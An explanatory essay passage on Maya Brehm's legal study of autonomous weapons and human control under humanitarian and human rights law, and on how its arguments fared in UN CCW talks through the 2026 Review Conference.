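Attackers must take "constant care" to spare civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Lawyers disagree about what these duties require when a machine selects the targets.

Brehm cites the lawyers Lieblich and Benvenisti, who argue for a duty to exercise continuous human discretion. They reason that nobody can determine in advance what will be "reasonable" or "feasible" in a particular situation, so people must remain able to change their minds. On this view, it is unlawful to leave the final decision to a program that nobody can alter in real time. Brehm adds that this does not outlaw cruise missiles, as long as people sufficiently limit the space and time in which the missiles operate independently.

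Peter Margulies asks for somewhat less, under a standard he calls "dynamic diligence". Under this standard, nobody has to approve each target beforehand, but commanders must limit where and for how long the system operates by itself. They must also assess it frequently and, where necessary, adjust its inputs, outputs and the way it works with soldiers.

Brehm derives her own standard from these two arguments: "continuous or at least frequent, periodic" control over each attack. An officer who watches continuously might stop the gun when the family comes back to the farmhouse, while one who checks every hour might find the family dead and could only protect the next one. Brehm does not say how frequent the checks must be. But the purpose of control is to notice changes and respond in time, which implies that the interval should depend on how fast things can change, so a gun beside a village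 would need much closer attention than a weapon in an empty stretch of sea.

Brehm argues more firmly that an army that chose to remove people from the selection of targets cannot use their absence to excuse a failure to warn civilians or recognize a mistake. If the army's sensors film the whole area, she thinks the law should require more of it.

### The case for judging in advance

Schmitt and Thurnher agree that IHL requires human judgement, but think people can exercise much of it before the weapon reaches its target. Programmers and commanders could set the maximum harm to civilians the system may cause when attacking a given type of target. For example, they consider it generally reasonable during intense fighting to value an enemy tank at one civilian life. An advanced system might raise the limit for a concentration of tanks, or adjust it depending on whether a tank is heading towards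 the front. People could also set a level of doubt above which the weapon must not fire. A small figure that might be a child would increase the doubt, and someone who is shooting would reduce it.

The commander then decides whether a system with these settings suits a particular battlefield, and remains responsible for that decision. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that a system launched long ago may rely on outdated information about where civilians go. They therefore say that using it generally becomes less reasonable the longer it has been since a human last programmed it. This is close to Brehm's reason for periodic checks, although they treat time as one factor in judging the commander and she derives a duty from it.

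Anderson and colleagues add that armies take many precautions when they plan a whole operation. The soldier who fires a missile often knows little about the wider situation and depends on those plans, and the same standard would in principle apply to a machine. They see no reason in principle why an AWS could not comply with targeting law, but they concede that precautions may be the hardest requirement for it to meet where civilians are present. They also treat a mandatory human override as a possible policy choice, whereas Brehm thinks the law already requires people to be able to intervene.

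Both articles also argue that autonomous weapons could save civilians. Machines don't get frightened, angry or tired as soldiers do. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. Schmitt and Thurnher also note that a machine has no need to preserve itself, so it could hold its fire until someone shot at it. Anderson and colleagues think faster weapons could help too, because civilians would have less time to move near a target after someone has identified it.

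Schmitt and Thurnher argue that a ban on AWS could endanger civilians. IHL requires attackers to choose, among the available weapons that would achieve the same military result, the one that endangers civilians least. If a treaty banned an AWS that was the safest choice, an army could lawfully use a less accurate weapon under human control, which could kill more civilians.

Brehm replies that this comparison rests on a hypothetical ability to reduce total wrongful deaths, whereas the legal test is what a reasonable commander should have done in the particular attack. She cites a supporter of sentry guns who admitted that an operator probably could not save the first civilians a gun wrongly targeted, but found this acceptable if the gun did not do "more harm than good" overall. A good average does not excuse a commander who could have prevented those deaths. She acknowledges, however, that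 IHL tolerates some wrongful deaths and contains little on how commanders must reach their decisions, which helps her opponents.

Her reply does not fully answer the argument about choosing the safest weapon. If an AWS would kill fewer civilians in a given attack, the duty to take precautions is itself a reason to use it. But an army can often use the accurate machine and have a person supervise it. The two sides conflict most sharply when supervision would make the weapon perform worse, for instance because an incoming missile leaves no time to react or the enemy is jamming communications. In 2013 Schmitt and Thurnher wrote that no fully autonomous weapons had moved beyond the design stage, so neither side had casualty figures from their use.

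### When capture becomes possible

IHL itself sometimes forbids automatic fire. Suppose guards at a prisoner-of-war camp install a gun that shoots any prisoner who tries to escape. The Third Geneva Convention calls the use of weapons against prisoners of war "an extreme measure" and requires a warning first. According to the ICRC's 1960 commentary, automatic fire is forbidden even against someone who steps over the camp's recognized "death line". Brehm concludes that the gun would be unlawful under both IHL and human rights law. A recorded warning would not solve the problem, because the gun would still use force against every escape attempt, and the law reserves that measure for extraordinary cases.

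Outside the camp, the rules can change during a single encounter. An enemy soldier might get inside a base's perimeter, lose his rifle and be surrounded. Brehm argues that once a state has enough control to arrest someone, it must return to law-enforcement rules, so it may no longer target him with the gun solely because he is an enemy soldier. The lawyers Gloria Gaggioli and Robert Kolb similarly propose applying conduct-of-hostilities rules only if the person is a lawful target, the violence is intense, and the state lacks enough control to arrest him.

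Other writers had suggested programming military robots to follow human rights law whenever the applicable rules were unclear, or using them only where one set of rules clearly applied. Brehm doubts that anyone can encode a whole body of law, and notes that human rights law is not stricter than the law of war in every respect. Robots restricted to legally clear situations would still need supervision, because someone would have to notice when the situation changed.

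Brehm's claim that there is a duty to return to law-enforcement rules is among her more disputed. Most experts at the 2012 ICRC meeting did not consider control over an area decisive, and Schmitt and Thurnher describe a fierce debate over whether soldiers must capture an enemy rather than kill him when they can. Opponents of such a duty say that he can save himself by surrendering, but this requires the person or machine aiming at him to be able to recognize a surrender.

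## What became of its arguments in the UN talks on autonomous weapons?

There is little direct evidence that "Defending the Boundary" influenced the talks. The record includes a side event about the paper and a citation in a scholarly article, neither of which shows that any government changed its position because of Brehm. Several of her ideas appear in texts that states drafted later, but other people in Geneva were making similar proposals, so the drafters may have taken the ideas from someone else.

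### Who used the briefing

Brehm took part in the debate before publishing her study. On 14 December 2016, during the conference that set up the GGE, she spoke at a lunchtime event held by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 60 non-governmental groups. According to the flyer, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the event would cover why existing law and weapons reviews were not enough. In her acknowledgements, Brehm thanks Neil Davison of the ICRC, Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 and others for comments on a draft of the study.

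The study received its most direct attention at a side event on 13 November 2017, the first day of the GGE's first session. The Geneva Academy and the Swiss foreign ministry held the event, which was based on the study and on a Harvard Law School study, *War-Algorithm Accountability*. Brehm spoke alongside Dustin Lewis of Harvard, and a Swiss official moderated. According to the event page, Geneva Academy's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), the speakers planned to cover the requirements of both IHL and human rights law.

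The GGE discussed legal questions the next day. *Losing control* (Acheson 2017) reports that Brazil wanted an international standard for what is acceptable under both bodies of law. Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC said that complying with IHL might require constant supervision and a communication link for cancelling a mission. Both remarks are close to Brehm's views, but they may have had other sources. Human Rights Watch had published a report on the human rights implications of "killer robots" in 2014, and the ICRC had been examining human control for some time.

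The scholarly citation is in *Stepping back from the brink* (*International Review of the Red Cross*, 2021), by the German political scientist Frank Sauer. Sauer argues that states should write a duty to keep meaningful human control into binding law. Brehm would agree, but Sauer cites only pages 15–16 of her study, from the chapter on what an autonomous weapon system is.

### "Targeting people"

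In November 2019 Brehm wrote a policy note for Article 36, *Targeting people*, addressed to CCW delegates. She confined it to combat "in keeping with the CCW's mandate", so it omits the policing cases at the centre of the 2017 briefing. The note proposes a ban on any use of AWS to target people, which she had not proposed in 2017.

Much of the reasoning about discretion, explanation and discrimination also appears in the briefing. Brehm adds that treating people differently because of something they cannot easily change, such as their sex, is especially hard to justify.

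Brehm's new example is the "signature strike", a drone attack on unidentified men who show characteristics that analysts associate with terrorism. People are still involved in every such strike, yet critics object that the analysts' categories do not match the legal definition of who may be attacked. Brehm expects the same problem with AWS. A sensor may detect a rifle, but that does not show that the person holding it is a lawful target, even when combined with data on his clothes, gestures and location.

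Brehm is also more suspicious of fenced zones than before. An army that cannot trust its weapon to spare civilians might clear an area and let the weapon fire at anyone still there. She warns that people found inside would then be expected to show that they are not targets, although IHL requires the attacker to establish that they are targets.

Brehm points out that states have often restricted weapons by whether they are used against people, as with exploding bullets, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. But she thinks that banning only autonomous weapons used against people would be insufficient, partly because weapons aimed at objects also kill the people inside or nearby. She criticizes an October 2019 German army paper for suggesting that prohibiting a narrow class of lethal anti-personnel systems would be enough. That would leave out multi-purpose weapons and those that manufacturers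 call less lethal.

The ICRC suggested a ban before Brehm's paper, which cites that suggestion, and has since formally proposed one. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by people or use them as a target profile. One reason it gave is that police might use such weapons once they were developed, which would probably violate the human rights rule that force must be a last resort. This is very close to Brehm's central argument, though the ICRC's footnote refers to the UN human rights office. The draft that states were considering did not include the ban.

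### Why the drafts leave out human rights law

Brehm wanted the CCW debate to include human rights law, but she knew that the treaty's scope was an obstacle. The treaty deals with weapons as means of warfare. A 2001 amendment extended it to civil wars but expressly excluded riots and other violence short of armed conflict. The CCW therefore does not regulate a police force that installs an autonomous gun at a power plant in peacetime.

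In 2019 CCW states endorsed eleven guiding principles on lethal AWS. The first is that IHL applies fully to these weapons, and none of the principles mentions human rights law. In 2023 the states strengthened the GGE's mandate, asking it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the Dutch chair pursued this through a "rolling text" that he revised from session to session.

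The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) refers repeatedly to IHL but never names human rights law. It requires compliance with "international law, in particular IHL", which is broad enough to include human rights law. The difference between the two bodies of law matters in the clause on investigations. States would need effective internal mechanisms for looking into possible violations of IHL, which is less than the independent investigations that human rights law requires.

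One clause could have affected policing indirectly. It would have states refrain from making or acquiring lethal AWS that cannot be used in compliance with IHL, and police cannot deploy a weapon that the state is not allowed to own. But a sentry gun might pass this test because it could comply with IHL on an empty stretch of front line, and nothing in the draft would then stop a government from moving it to an airport. The ICRC's proposed ban would close this gap better because it would cover developing anti-personnel AWS as well as using them.

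Governments that want human rights law in the rules mostly argue that the law of war alone does not cover all the questions autonomous weapons raise. Brazil's request in 2017 was an early example. In February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for a treaty that would ensure compliance with both the law of war and human rights law, and take account of ethics.

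By contrast, France said in 2017 that IHL was sufficient and saw no need to codify ethical rules beyond existing law. Russia said that the problem with IHL was poor compliance, not a lack of rules. In September 2026, Türkiye similarly insisted that references to human control create no legal standards beyond existing IHL.

These are arguments against making new law, so they do not really rebut Brehm's argument, which relies on existing human rights law. A government could accept that no new rule is needed and still acknowledge that police robots must respect the right to life. A better objection is that the CCW is the wrong place to discuss policing. But that does not justify leaving human rights law out of discussions about war, because Brehm's premise is that it continues to apply there. Governments that reject this premise, or deny that their human rights treaties bind them abroad, have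 a further reason to keep human rights law out of the talks.

The supporters of a treaty also chose not to hold out for the inclusion of human rights law. In September 2025 Brazil told the GGE, on behalf of 42 states, that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and by September 2026 more than 70 states supported negotiating from the GGE's elements. Brazil had asked for human rights law eight years earlier but was now ready to start from a text without it. That was probably sensible in a body that decides by consensus, but it left the issue to campaigners. The UN's disarmament office lists a side event that Stop Killer Robots held at the GGE's last session, entitled "Humanitarian and rights concerns unaddressed" (UNODA 2026).

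### Limits on attacks, and human control

Brehm's other two proposals did better in the talks. In the 2019 principles, states had asked only for "human-machine interaction", which could take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. They agreed that people remain responsible because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", but set no limits on where or for how long an autonomous weapon system could operate.

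The December 2025 draft was much more specific. It described "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as necessary to comply with international law and listed ways to provide it, including limits on "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". A human would have to assess the legal obligations, and the system could not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. The limit on the number of engagements, which the draft added to Brehm's limits on area and time, would help with a sentry gun that fires at forty people in a week.

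There are still important differences between the draft and Brehm's standard:

- Brehm wanted limits on every individual attack, whereas the draft would limit "the scale of the operation". An operation can include many attacks, and the draft, like the briefing, contains no maximum area or duration.
- Brehm wanted people to watch each attack continuously or check it frequently. Under the draft, states should be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" build in a self-destruct or similar mechanism. The "or" would allow a weapon that nobody can call back, provided that it eventually disables itself.
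- The drafters wrote that control "is needed" and that states "should" ensure it. They used much firmer words, such as "prohibited", for attacks on civilians, which IHL already forbids. A lawyer could therefore argue that the list of control measures is advice.

All of this was provisional, because no part of the text had consensus until the whole text did. The ICRC regretted that by July 2026 the draft no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank is much less likely to change its use than a bus, which may be carrying soldiers when the weapon is launched and schoolchildren when it strikes. The ICRC still thought the remaining measures on human judgement and control were worth defending.

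Brehm's arguments came under pressure at the last session, from 31 August to 4 September. In *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, Yu (2026) cites a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats worked through the text in the final 15 hours and removed a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. The ICRC had called predictability and reliability essential to meaningful control, and Brehm's idea of control depends on them too.

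The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report did not fully reflect the progress made, but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. But states disagreed about what they had accepted. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of that day's meeting, Türkiye's delegate said the references to human control should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also opposed using the report as a step towards a binding treaty.

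The report characterizes a lethal AWS by whether the system "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by its operator. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that a system's purpose and primary function are irrelevant. On this reading, a turret like the Super aEgis II might count as a lethal AWS even if an operator has to unlock it before it fires, as long as it could fire by itself once someone removed the lock. Outsiders could then judge whether a gun counts as one without finding out how an army has set it.

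But the same wording may be too broad to work well. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that the report describes a "combination" of weapons and components "operating together", which could include distant sensors in a changing network. States might then have to treat a sensor as part of a weapon because it could contribute to targeting. Brehm raised the same difficulty in 2017.

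### Other UN forums

The human rights argument has been taken up more in bodies that are not limited to warfare. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AWS by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. In it, states affirmed that human rights law applies to these weapons. The CCW drafts contain no such statement. Russia and India voted against the resolution. India argued that the CCW was the right forum and that a parallel process would duplicate its work. A second resolution passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3 and led to consultations in New York in May 2025, open to all UN members.

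Such resolutions do not bind states, and voting for one is much easier for a government than accepting a treaty. But they need only a majority to pass, so no single government can keep human rights law out of them.

In October 2022, the Human Rights Council, the UN's main human rights body, asked its advisory committee to study the human rights implications of new military technologies. These implications are at best a side issue in the CCW.

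Human Rights Watch developed the argument further in *A Hazard to Human Rights*, an April 2025 report written with Harvard's human rights clinic. The report covers policing as well as war, and finds that AWS would conflict with the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and a remedy, and with the principles of dignity and non-discrimination. Most of this overlaps with Brehm's study, though the report gives more attention to protesters. Its lead author, Bonnie Docherty, had spoken alongside Brehm in December 2016. But Human Rights Watch was continuing work it had begun in 2014, three years before Brehm's study, so the overlap is at most parallel reasoning.

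Supporters of these other forums still sought negotiations in the CCW. In September 2026 the UN human rights office co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the ICRC and two private organizations. Ministers and UN officials there urged states to begin negotiating a binding instrument at the CCW's Review Conference that November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

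### What the Review Conference decided

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on Saturday 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. Its 128 member states decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They left its legal status open. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

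Early in the week, a clear majority had supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states favoured a deadline of one year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's coverage, names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leaders of the group that wanted the shorter deadline.

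*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the proposal shrank. Løvold openly supports a treaty, but describes each change of wording. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark text that is not agreed. On Friday delegates considered a "framework protocol" to specify and codify IHL, strengthen its implementation and develop further rules "where appropriate". The majority then gave up the word "protocol" in stages, hoping that Russia and the United States would agree.

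At about two in the morning, the text still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

For Brehm's proposals, this means that negotiators can still use the GGE's work on limits and human control, but no state has a new legal duty. None of the wording that Løvold reports mentions human rights law, and the Friday proposal was explicitly about IHL. States could still turn the future instrument into a binding protocol, but any one of them can block this under the consensus rule. Løvold concludes that governments serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to work outside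 the CCW, as they did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. A treaty made that way could also cover policing, but Russia and the United States could decline to join.
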